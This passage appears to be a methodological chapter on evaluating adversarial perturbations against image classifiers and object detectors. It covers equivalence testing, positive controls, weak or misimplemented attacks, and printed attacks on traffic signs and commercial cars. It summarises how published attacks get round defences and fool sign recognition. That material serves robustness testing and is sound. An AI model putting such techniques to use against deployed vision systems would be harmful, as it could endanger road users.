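Suppose the evaluator tests a different perturbation on the 500 images of the invented example. The classifier correctly labels 410 of the transformed clean copies, as before, and 405 of the transformed perturbed copies. Accuracy drops by 1 percentage point, and McNemar's $z$ is 0.6, which is far from significant.

When a test finds no effect, the evaluator has to rule out three other explanations before concluding that the classifier withstood the attack. The test may have been too small to detect the effect, the pipeline may have destroyed the perturbation before it reached the classifier, or the attacker's program may have optimised the perturbation badly.

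### What the interval leaves open

In this test, the classifier gets only the clean copy right for 38 images and only the perturbed copy right for 33. The drop in accuracy has a standard error of 1.685 points, so its 95% interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3 points. The interval includes both zero and 3 points, so if a drop of 3 points would matter to whoever uses the classifier, the result is inconclusive.

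A small sample makes a finding of no effect more likely, but *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that it doesn't make the groups more equal.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator names a margin $\delta$, the smallest effect worth caring about, and assumes that the true effect is at least that large until the data rule it out. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, which consists of two one-sided tests. With an observed drop $\bar d$ of 1 point and a margin of 3,

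$$z_{\text{drop}}=\frac{\delta-\bar d}{\mathrm{SE}}=\frac{3-1}{1.685}\approx1.19,\qquad z_{\text{rise}}=\frac{\delta+\bar d}{\mathrm{SE}}=\frac{3+1}{1.685}\approx2.37.$$

Each value has to exceed 1.645 for significance at the 5% level. The data therefore exclude a 3-point rise in accuracy, but not a 3-point drop. The evaluator can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% interval, here −1.8 to 3.8, lies entirely between −3 and 3. (It is the 90% interval because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.)

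If only harm matters, the evaluator can drop the test for a rise in accuracy. The remaining test, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test, also fails here.

With 2,000 images and the same proportions, the standard error would halve, and the upper end of the 90% interval would fall to 2.4 points. The evaluator could then report that the perturbation lowers accuracy by less than 3 points. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the effect would be real but too small to matter.

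Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined privacy-preserving training with methods for proving who owns a model, and set an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points of accuracy. On a dataset of clothing pictures, the change in accuracy was detectable but within the margin. They ran the equivalence test only when an ordinary test had found a difference. On two other datasets the ordinary test found none, so they didn't run the equivalence test, although that is when it is most needed. They had trained only five or ten models per condition, so the ordinary test could have missed a difference.

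### Choosing the margin

The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, an evaluator who got an interval of −1.8 to 3.8 could choose a margin of 4 and declare the perturbation harmless. The margin also has to be greater than zero because, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the whole population.

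The best margins are based on the consequences of an error. The same guide gives an example from back pain research, where patients mark their pain on a 100 mm line. Patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" once the difference reaches 9 mm, so researchers treat anything smaller as unimportant. Similarly, the owner of a classifier that sorts parcels might know that staff can re-sort 3 more parcels in every hundred without falling behind, which would justify a margin of 3 percentage points.

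When the purpose is to check a published attack, the margin can be calculated from the original test. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication study in psychology, set its margin at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. If the original test had a standard error of 1.4 points, that margin is about 2.1 points. Ruling out an effect that large would show that the original test was too small to reliably detect any effect the attack might have, which undermines the published evidence. It would not show that a 2-point drop is harmless.

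A margin in percentage points also has to suit the baseline accuracy, because 3 points can be a large share of the correct answers when that accuracy is low.

### Finding where the effect disappears

A narrow interval around zero doesn't explain why the perturbation had no effect. To narrow down the cause, the evaluator can test the perturbation without any transformations. If accuracy still doesn't change, the transformations aren't the cause, and the evaluator should examine the attack. If accuracy drops sharply, something in the pipeline removed the effect.

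A positive control is a perturbation that the evaluator already knows works on this classifier. The evaluator first tests it without transformations, then adds them one at a time, also measuring clean accuracy at each stage.

| Stage | Clean | Positive control | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| In memory, no transformation | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Saved and reloaded | 92% | 32% | 60 points |
| + perspective | 90% | 37% | 53 points |
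| + brightness | 89% | 38% | 51 points |
| + blur | 87% | 44% | 43 points |
| + resizing | 84% | 81% | 3 points |
| + noise | 82% | 80% | 2 points |

The effect may disappear when the program resizes the image. This could be a genuine result, if shrinking averages away the pattern, or a fault, such as code that shrinks every image to a thumbnail and enlarges it again. To find out, the evaluator can set the resizing factor to 1, which should leave the image unchanged. If the effect is still missing, the code is at fault. If it returns and then fades gradually as the factor gets smaller, the perturbation can't survive shrinking. The zero-perturbation check would miss such a fault in the code.

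Resizing alone may not explain the 40-point loss at the resizing stage, because the blur had already weakened the pattern. Also testing each operation by itself shows whether any one of them removes the effect or whether it takes a combination.

The positive control should have the same size and texture as the perturbation under test. A bold patch can survive a pipeline that erases faint, fine-grained changes, so its success is little evidence that those changes survive too. If a matching control, optimised over the same transformations, still works at the last stage, the pipeline is not the reason the tested perturbation had no effect.

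### Attacks that were too weak

Most attacks find a perturbation by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the classifier err. Some operations make the gradient useless. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the output, and the optimiser has no direction to follow. Random transformations cause a different problem, because the gradient changes each time a new transformation is drawn.

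Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how often broken gradients had misled researchers. They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on such gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits the defenders had set.

One of the six defences resized each image at random and padded it to a fixed size. Its inventors had tried attacks that optimised over a small, fixed set of random patterns, and the strongest still left 32.8% accuracy on images that the classifier had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran such an attack, using expectation over transformation with new draws at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. They counted an attack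 as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten of ten random draws.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes a successful attack on a defence built on ordinary image operations, including cropping, JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels. For compression, the attack compressed the image as usual but computed the gradient as if compression had changed nothing, and this approximation was good enough for the optimiser to succeed. So even when a positive control shows that compression erases one perturbation, an attacker who accounts for compression may find another that survives it.

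Expectation over transformation can itself be too weak. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, attacked classifiers that randomly transform several copies of each input and average the outputs. They computed each perturbation once and measured accuracy with ten random seeds. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with perturbations capped at 8/255, and on Imagenette, ten classes of full-size ImageNet photographs, with perturbations capped at 16/255.

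| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Common EOT attack | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

Their summary gives the reduction in accuracy as 19% for the common attack and 83% for the new one. These are percentage points on Imagenette, where accuracy fell from 89% to about 70% under the common attack and to 6% under the new one. Relative to clean accuracy, the reductions are about 20% and 93%. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks differ by only 4 points, so an attack that is weak on one dataset can be nearly adequate on another.

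AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, lowered accuracy on Imagenette by less than 4 points, which an evaluator could easily have taken as evidence of robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that its attacks usually stop once the classifier misclassifies the image. That works when the classifier always gives the same output for the same image. Under random transformations, a single misclassification may be due to chance, and the attack then stops before it has found a perturbation that works on most draws of the transformation.

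Their own attack changed the quantity the optimiser maximises, how it computes gradients inside the network, and how it combines successive steps, and all three changes mattered. Accuracy fell to 23% with only the new way of combining steps, and to 51% with the other two changes but no memory of earlier steps. They attribute the improvement to steadier gradient estimates, since the strongest attacks were also those whose gradients varied least between draws. The attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, so an evaluator who stopped after 50 would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

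### The same attack in different software

Even a well-designed attack can fail because of the code that runs it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes through the classifier per image. Their measure, optimality, compares the perturbations that an attack finds with the smallest that any of the attacks found for the same images. They plot accuracy against the permitted size of the perturbation and take the area $A$ under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. Then

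$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}},$$

where $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, $A^{*}$ is the area for the best perturbations found by any attack, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the size at which those perturbations bring accuracy to zero. An attack that always matches the best gets 100%, and one that never succeeds within that size gets 0%.

On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack, with a limit on the total change to all pixels, had an optimality of 90.9% in its inventors' code and about 26% in ART, a widely used library. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random starts, which was set to 1 in the original code and 5 in ART. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the program could look for smaller perturbations. The gap would probably shrink if more passes were allowed.

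These figures are not success rates. With no limit on perturbation size, the original succeeded on 100% of images and the ART version on 98.8%, so a quick check that the attack works would have raised little suspicion. The inventors' code isn't always the better choice. On ImageNet, with a cap on the change to each colour value, it reached 39.1%, against 97% for another library that maximised a different quantity by default. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise auditing an implementation before relying on it.

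### Checking the attack

Some checks need no new software. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a many-step attack should do better than a single-step one, allowing larger changes should raise the success rate, and allowing very large ones should reduce accuracy to chance. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner add that random search should not find adversarial examples that the attack missed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) introduces automatic tests for six ways the optimisation can go wrong.

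Comparing one-step and iterative perturbations is valid only if the attacker optimised both for the test conditions. For example, Kurakin and colleagues' one-step method beat their iterative methods in photographs, but they had optimised all the perturbations for the digital file.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a positive control for the attack, which plants an adversarial example that a good attack ought to find. For each clean image, they generate some random copies with small changes and others with changes of exactly the maximum permitted size. They then replace the network's last layer with one trained to tell the two groups apart. If it separates them perfectly, every copy in the second group is an adversarial example by construction. Finally, they run the original attack on this modified classifier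 and require it to succeed on at least 95% of images.

In eleven of thirteen published evaluations, the attack failed this test. One attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues discovered that part of the network was still changing during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

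The test can also be too easy. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, a pass means little. A pass also doesn't rule out every mistake. One attack passed although the evaluation had used it wrongly, aiming it away from the classifier's answer rather than from the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's errors. Under random transformations, the modified classifier would also have to recognise the planted example after most draws, or even a good attack could fail the test.

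### When the classifier may really resist

If the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter, the positive control still works through the pipeline, and the attack passes its checks, then it is reasonable to explain the result by the classifier's resistance. Running the same attack on an ordinary classifier behind the same pipeline gives further evidence. If the ordinary classifier's accuracy collapses, the difference probably lies in the classifier, although the attack may still suit one network better than the other.

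Almost no effect is a suspicious result when the permitted change is large. Adversarial training was one of the two defences whose claims Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not overturn, yet in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests on Imagenette, an attack cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 78% to 37%. A classifier that loses only 1 percentage point under the same limit on the change would be far more robust than one of the most dependable defences, so a faulty attack is the likelier explanation.

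One perturbation that lowers accuracy on new draws by more than its controls do is enough to show that the classifier is vulnerable under those transformations. If a fixed perturbation fails, another might still succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. More failed attacks can make resistance more plausible, but only a mathematical guarantee covers perturbations that nobody has tried.

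The evaluator's claim should name the attack, its size limit, its number of steps, the transformations and the margin. The test can support the claim that the perturbation lowered accuracy by less than 3 points under the tested transformations, but not the broader claim that the classifier is robust to adversarial perturbations.

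## Whether the result holds for real photographs

Testing with random transformations measures a perturbation's effect on software-generated images. If the claim is about photographs taken with a camera, the evaluator also has to check that the generated images are similar enough to photographs for the result to apply to them. In published comparisons, most perturbations were less effective when photographed than in the digital test, but a few were more effective.

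### What a synthetic distribution leaves out

A printer can't reproduce every colour that an image file can hold, so printing may alter a perturbation. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, kept the colour values of their patches between 32 and 223 for this reason. The camera then sharpens, denoises, colour-corrects and compresses the picture, often differently for each scene. If the camera moves during the exposure, the image smears in one direction, which an ordinary Gaussian blur doesn't imitate.

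Even an operation that the program includes may be simulated incorrectly. DARTS, the traffic-sign pipeline, imitates changing light by adding a constant to every pixel. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) multiplied the brightness instead, because they considered this closer to how light changes outdoors.

Conditions in real photographs are also correlated. A camera needs a longer exposure in dim light, so dark photographs tend to be blurred as well, whereas most programs sample brightness and blur independently. Suppose half of all photographs are both dark and blurred, and the other half are neither. A program that samples the two conditions independently at the same rates would make only a quarter of its images both dark and blurred, and a quarter neither. A perturbation that works under either condition alone but not under both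 together would then work on 75% of the synthetic images but only 50% of the photographs. A perturbation that fails under either condition would work on 25% of the synthetic images and 50% of the photographs. The program can therefore overstate or understate an effect even if it uses the correct range for each condition.

Many tests give the classifier a cropped object. A real system has to find the object first, and the box it draws may be too large or off-centre. A perturbation that depends on a particular crop can then fail. But a perturbation may also succeed by stopping the system from finding the object.

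### Stop signs at two distances

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether perturbations still fool a model when the camera's distance changes. They cropped 100 photographs of stop signs and computed three perturbations for each against the object detector YOLO. They printed the clean and perturbed signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For 30 other photographs, they computed the perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier, although according to their table YOLO scored these prints too.

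The table shows the share of prints in which YOLO found a stop sign. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. L-BFGS is an optimiser that searches for small changes.

| Perturbation | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m | Effect at 0.5 m | Effect at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 signs) | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| One-step, against YOLO | 57% | 29% | 8 points | −1 point |
| Iterative, against YOLO | 29% | 27% | 36 points | 1 point |
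| L-BFGS, against YOLO | 34% | 33% | 31 points | −5 points |
| None (30 signs) | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| One-step, against classifier | 47% | 7% | 20 points | 23 points |
| Iterative, against classifier | 40% | 20% | 27 points | 10 points |
| L-BFGS, against classifier | 67% | 34% | 0 points | −4 points |

The attacks on YOLO had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. This is only partly because YOLO found just 28% of the clean signs at that distance, which left less room for an effect. At 0.5 metres the iterative attack removed 55% of the detections. Removing the same share at 1.5 metres would have lowered the detection rate by about 15 points, but the measured effect was 1 point, with a 95% interval of roughly −11 to 13 even if we ignore the pairing.

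The one-step attack on the classifier became stronger with distance, removing 30% of the detections at 0.5 metres and 77% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues suggest that its coarser pattern showed up better from further away. This result comes from only 30 prints.

They also fixed a few printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the perturbed signs. In one drive it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and classified it correctly in the rest. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could take a majority vote over the frames. They also noticed that YOLO detected a real stop sign from farther away than it detected any of the printed signs, including the clean ones. The right baseline for a printed adversarial sign is therefore a printed clean sign.

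None of these attacks was optimised over distances or angles. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack on YOLO wasted effort, because it targeted the detector's whole output rather than just its confidence in "stop sign". Their experiment shows that these perturbations were fragile, but it leaves open whether anyone could make one that works from most viewpoints.

### Classifiers and detectors

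Adversarial perturbations can still fool classifiers in real photographs. Athalye and colleagues showed this with printed objects optimised over many viewpoints. The stickers and posters in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* also fooled classifiers from a range of distances and angles.

Lu's group replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the altered stop signs did not fool the standard detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The original test used a classifier on photographs that had been cropped to the sign and resized. A detector has to find the sign itself and can't place its box around the sign very precisely, so the pattern must also work when the box shifts. Lu's group said there was no evidence that such patterns existed.

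Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), by the same group, described patterns that did work. The physical changes that the sticker attack had considered for classifiers were not enough for detectors, so its inventors extended the method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Their posters and stickers caused a detector to ignore a stop sign in different scenes, from varying distances and angles.

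*ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN, using patterns bold enough for people to notice. The paper includes a hand-picked set of ordinary stop signs that the detector misread, some with graffiti or stickers. A bold pattern may cause some errors just by making the sign look unusual, so a sign with an ordinary sticker is a useful control in a photographic test.

Both sides of the dispute were partly right. Attackers can make perturbations that still work when the distance changes and that fool detectors, but success at one distance, or on a cropped image, is poor evidence that a perturbation will work at other distances or fool a detector.

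### Patches rendered onto real road signs

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) tried to make digital tests more realistic without printing thousands of patches. They used 14,651 road signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, they worked out the perspective from four points on its outline, and the contrast and brightness from its colours. Their program adjusts a patch to match all three before pasting it onto the sign.

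They optimised one patch for each type of sign, using five photographs that they left out of the test. The table shows the share of signs that three ordinary detectors missed.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

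The 10-inch patch raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 percentage points, and the two large patches raised it by 46 to 54. On versions of Faster R-CNN and YOLOF trained to resist patches, the 10-inch patch added less than 2 points. These results include no plain patch for comparison, so some of the misses may come from the patch covering part of the sign.

Hingun and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler synthetic test, like those common in earlier work. In that test, they rotated one standard drawing of each sign by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at a random position on a street photograph. For this comparison, they sorted the signs into 11 groups by shape and size.

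| Detector | Synthetic, no patch | Realistic, no patch | Synthetic, 10-inch patch | Realistic, 10-inch patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 19.8% | 20.2% | 76.9% | 50.5% |
| YOLOF | 17.0% | 17.1% | 89.8% | 48.6% |
| DINO | 12.7% | 12.8% | 58.8% | 36.2% |

Without a patch, the two tests' results differ by at most half a point. With the patch, the effect is 46 to 73 points in the synthetic test and 23 to 32 in the realistic test. (The paper's text gives 8 to 12 points for the realistic test, which doesn't match its table.) An evaluator who compared the tests only without a patch would have thought the synthetic test was realistic, even though it roughly doubled the patch's effect.

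Part of the gap may come from the attack, because Hingun and colleagues optimised the synthetic patches on the same drawings they used for testing, whereas the realistic patches were tested on photographs of signs the optimiser had never used. But lighting clearly matters. When they left the lighting step out of the realistic test, attack success rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

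The realistic patches are still digital, so Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering against printed patches. They photographed 44 pairs of signs, with and without a printed patch, then pasted a digital patch onto each clean photograph and compared it with the real one. A full perspective transform placed the patch's corners more accurately than shifting and scaling alone, with an average error of 1.13 rather than 1.72.

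This is a good example of how to check a simulation, but it has two gaps. They chose the lighting settings on the same 44 pairs they used to report the error, so the error on new photographs would probably be a little higher. They also compared the patches' corners and colours, but not the detectors' outputs. A small difference in colour might change a detector's output a lot or not at all.

### Identical conditions in a simulator

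Outdoors, the sun and the camera move between shots, so it is hard to photograph several versions of an object under identical conditions. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *PADetBench* by using a driving simulator. For each attack, they rendered 7,200 images covering ten kinds of weather, five distances and 16 camera angles. They also rendered clean and random-noise versions under the same conditions.

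Lian and colleagues tested 23 attacks and 48 detectors. Attacks on vehicles lowered a detector's average recall, the share of objects it finds, by up to 50%, while attacks on pedestrians lowered it by less than 20%. The attacks were generally less effective than in their original papers. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because the detectors were newer and the conditions were more varied. Both changed at once, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

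The reported success rate compares each attack only with the clean images, so a reader who wants the effect specific to the adversarial pattern has to use the noise results instead. Noise capped at a small amplitude is also a weak control for a bold pattern that covers a whole car. A simulator can match the viewing conditions exactly across the clean, noise and attack images, but it leaves out the printer and the real camera.

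### Prints in front of a camera

Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, compared digital attacks with filmed ones. They printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They also filmed an unaltered stop sign, and no classifier ever gave it the attacker's label. The chance level for the target rate was therefore zero, but this doesn't measure the classifiers' other errors.

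They filmed attacks on three network designs, each trained once on American signs and once on German ones. For each network they made an inconspicuous perturbation, meant to look like dirt or graffiti, and a more visible one.

| Network and training data | Target rate, inconspicuous | Target rate, visible |
|---|---|---|
| Small, American | 100% | 100% |
| Large, American | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| With alignment module, American | 0% | 0% |
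| Small, German | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| Large, German | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| With alignment module, German | 0% | 100% |

In the digital test, the American network with the alignment module assigned the attacker's label to the image from the visible attack with 99.99% confidence, but it never assigned that label on film. Pavlitska and colleagues write that attacks on this design worked in three of four filmed cases, but their table shows only one. They suggest that the nearly invisible perturbations may have been too faint for the camera, but say this doesn't fully explain the gap between the digital and filmed results.

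High confidence on one digital image is a poor predictor of results on film. Each film percentage comes from similar frames of a single sign, so 39.1% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate for other signs.

Ji and colleagues photographed printed signs with adversarial patches along their edges, from three distances and three angles. The signs fooled the network they were made for 78.3% of the time, and three other networks 43% to 52% of the time. Photographing alone did not cause these errors, because four classifiers had correctly classified all the matching clean prints.

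Ji and colleagues printed only the examples that had transferred best to other networks, and printing probably lowered their success rate by close to 20 points, because successful examples fooled the original network nearly every time when the team retested them digitally. The drop is only 6 points when measured from the best digital success rate against the first network, 84.1%, but that rate covers the whole digital test set. Success also fell with distance. The team cropped the photographs before classifying them, so the test doesn't cover detection.

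### Signs read by real cars

Morgulis and colleagues tested speed-limit signs on a commercial car whose recognition system they couldn't inspect. They computed the perturbations against their own classifier and displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television. They photographed each altered sign and its clean original from the same camera positions, and scored the pairs with a second classifier. They kept about 100 signs that fooled this second classifier in more than 90% of the views where it read the clean sign correctly.

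After a further selection by hand, Morgulis and colleagues printed signs at full size and drove past them on a test track. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap. This shows that a printed perturbation can work on a commercial system, but 40% is not the attack's general success rate, because they printed only the most promising candidates. They also counted it as a success when the system froze for about a minute. The track had clean signs too, but they give no error rate for those.

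Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that published attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs were much less successful across four commercial vehicle models. As a positive control for their copies of the attacks, they first reproduced three of them on the original research models. The success rates were 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

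The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. But some attacks hid a sign from a particular car every time, including one with a success rate below 20% in its original paper. These differences between cars would be lost in an average, and someone who tested only one car could conclude either that the attacks always work or that they never do.

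Memory may be part of the explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that once these systems have detected a sign, they commonly keep it on record until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the system might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the chance that it works every time is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once, so with a 10% chance at each moment it would succeed about 88% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so the true figures would be less extreme, but memory would still make hiding a sign harder and creating one easier. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge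 of the model.

Printed perturbations can reliably fool some commercial sign readers, but most published attacks that researchers have tried on cars failed. These results come from particular vehicles and software versions. They are also weak evidence about vision-language models, which process images differently and need to be tested on their own photographs.

### Checking a synthetic test with photographs

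An evaluator can check a synthetic test with a few hundred photographs. In the invented example, the evaluator picks 200 of the 500 images at random and prints a clean, a control and an adversarial version of each. All three have to come from the same printer, as in Kurakin and colleagues' printed pairs. The evaluator photographs them from the same position and in the same light, and randomises the order so that a gradual change in daylight doesn't favour one version.

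The distances, angles and lighting should match the conditions in which people will use the classifier. If the evaluator takes them from the program's ranges instead, the photographs won't include any condition that the program leaves out. After choosing these conditions, the evaluator sets half the images aside.

A weak perturbation is unsuitable for this check. With 10% discordant pairs, a 6-point effect measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 3 points, and narrowing the 95% interval to 3 points either way would take about 410 images. It is better to start with a strong perturbation of similar texture, optimised over the same transformations. Suppose the first 100 images give these results.

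| Version | Accuracy, synthetic test | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82% | 81% |
| Control | 80% | 79% |
| Strong adversarial | 42% | 66% |

The evaluator first compares the clean results under real and synthetic conditions, which agree here. If the classifier had scored 60% on the clean photographs, the real conditions would be harsher than the synthetic ones, and the evaluator would need to correct this mismatch before interpreting the effects. A score of 92% would suggest that the program's transformations are too harsh.

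The specific effect is 38 points in the synthetic test and 13 in the photographs. If 42 pairs are discordant in the first comparison and 19 in the second, the 25-point difference has a standard error of about 7, even without accounting for both tests using the same images. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. As in *REAP*, the effects differ even though the baselines agree.

To find the cause, the evaluator can measure the missing steps. A printed colour chart shows how the printer and camera change colours, and a photograph of a sharp black edge shows how much they blur it. The evaluator then adds these changes to the program one at a time. If the measured colour change alone reduces the synthetic effect from 38 points to 15, printing is the likely reason for most of the gap.

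The new ranges should come from such measurements. If the evaluator adjusted blur, noise and brightness until the effect came to 13 points, many wrong combinations would fit. The evaluator then tests the revised program on the other 100 images, preferably photographed on a different day. Before comparing the results, the evaluator decides how large a disagreement is acceptable. If the whole interval for the disagreement lies within that limit, the program can stand in for photographs taken under these conditions, and the evaluator can run it on all 500 images. Otherwise, the main result should come from the photographs.

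The attacker should also re-optimise the perturbation over the revised ranges, because one that accounts for the printer's colour change may succeed where the old one failed. Testing the new perturbation requires new prints.

If the real system includes a detector, the evaluator can run each photograph through the whole system, then crop it by hand and run it through the classifier alone. An effect that appears only in the hand-cropped photographs is lost when the detector is included. For a vision-language model that accepts whole photographs, the evaluator should upload them through the same app or service as its users, which may resize or compress them again.
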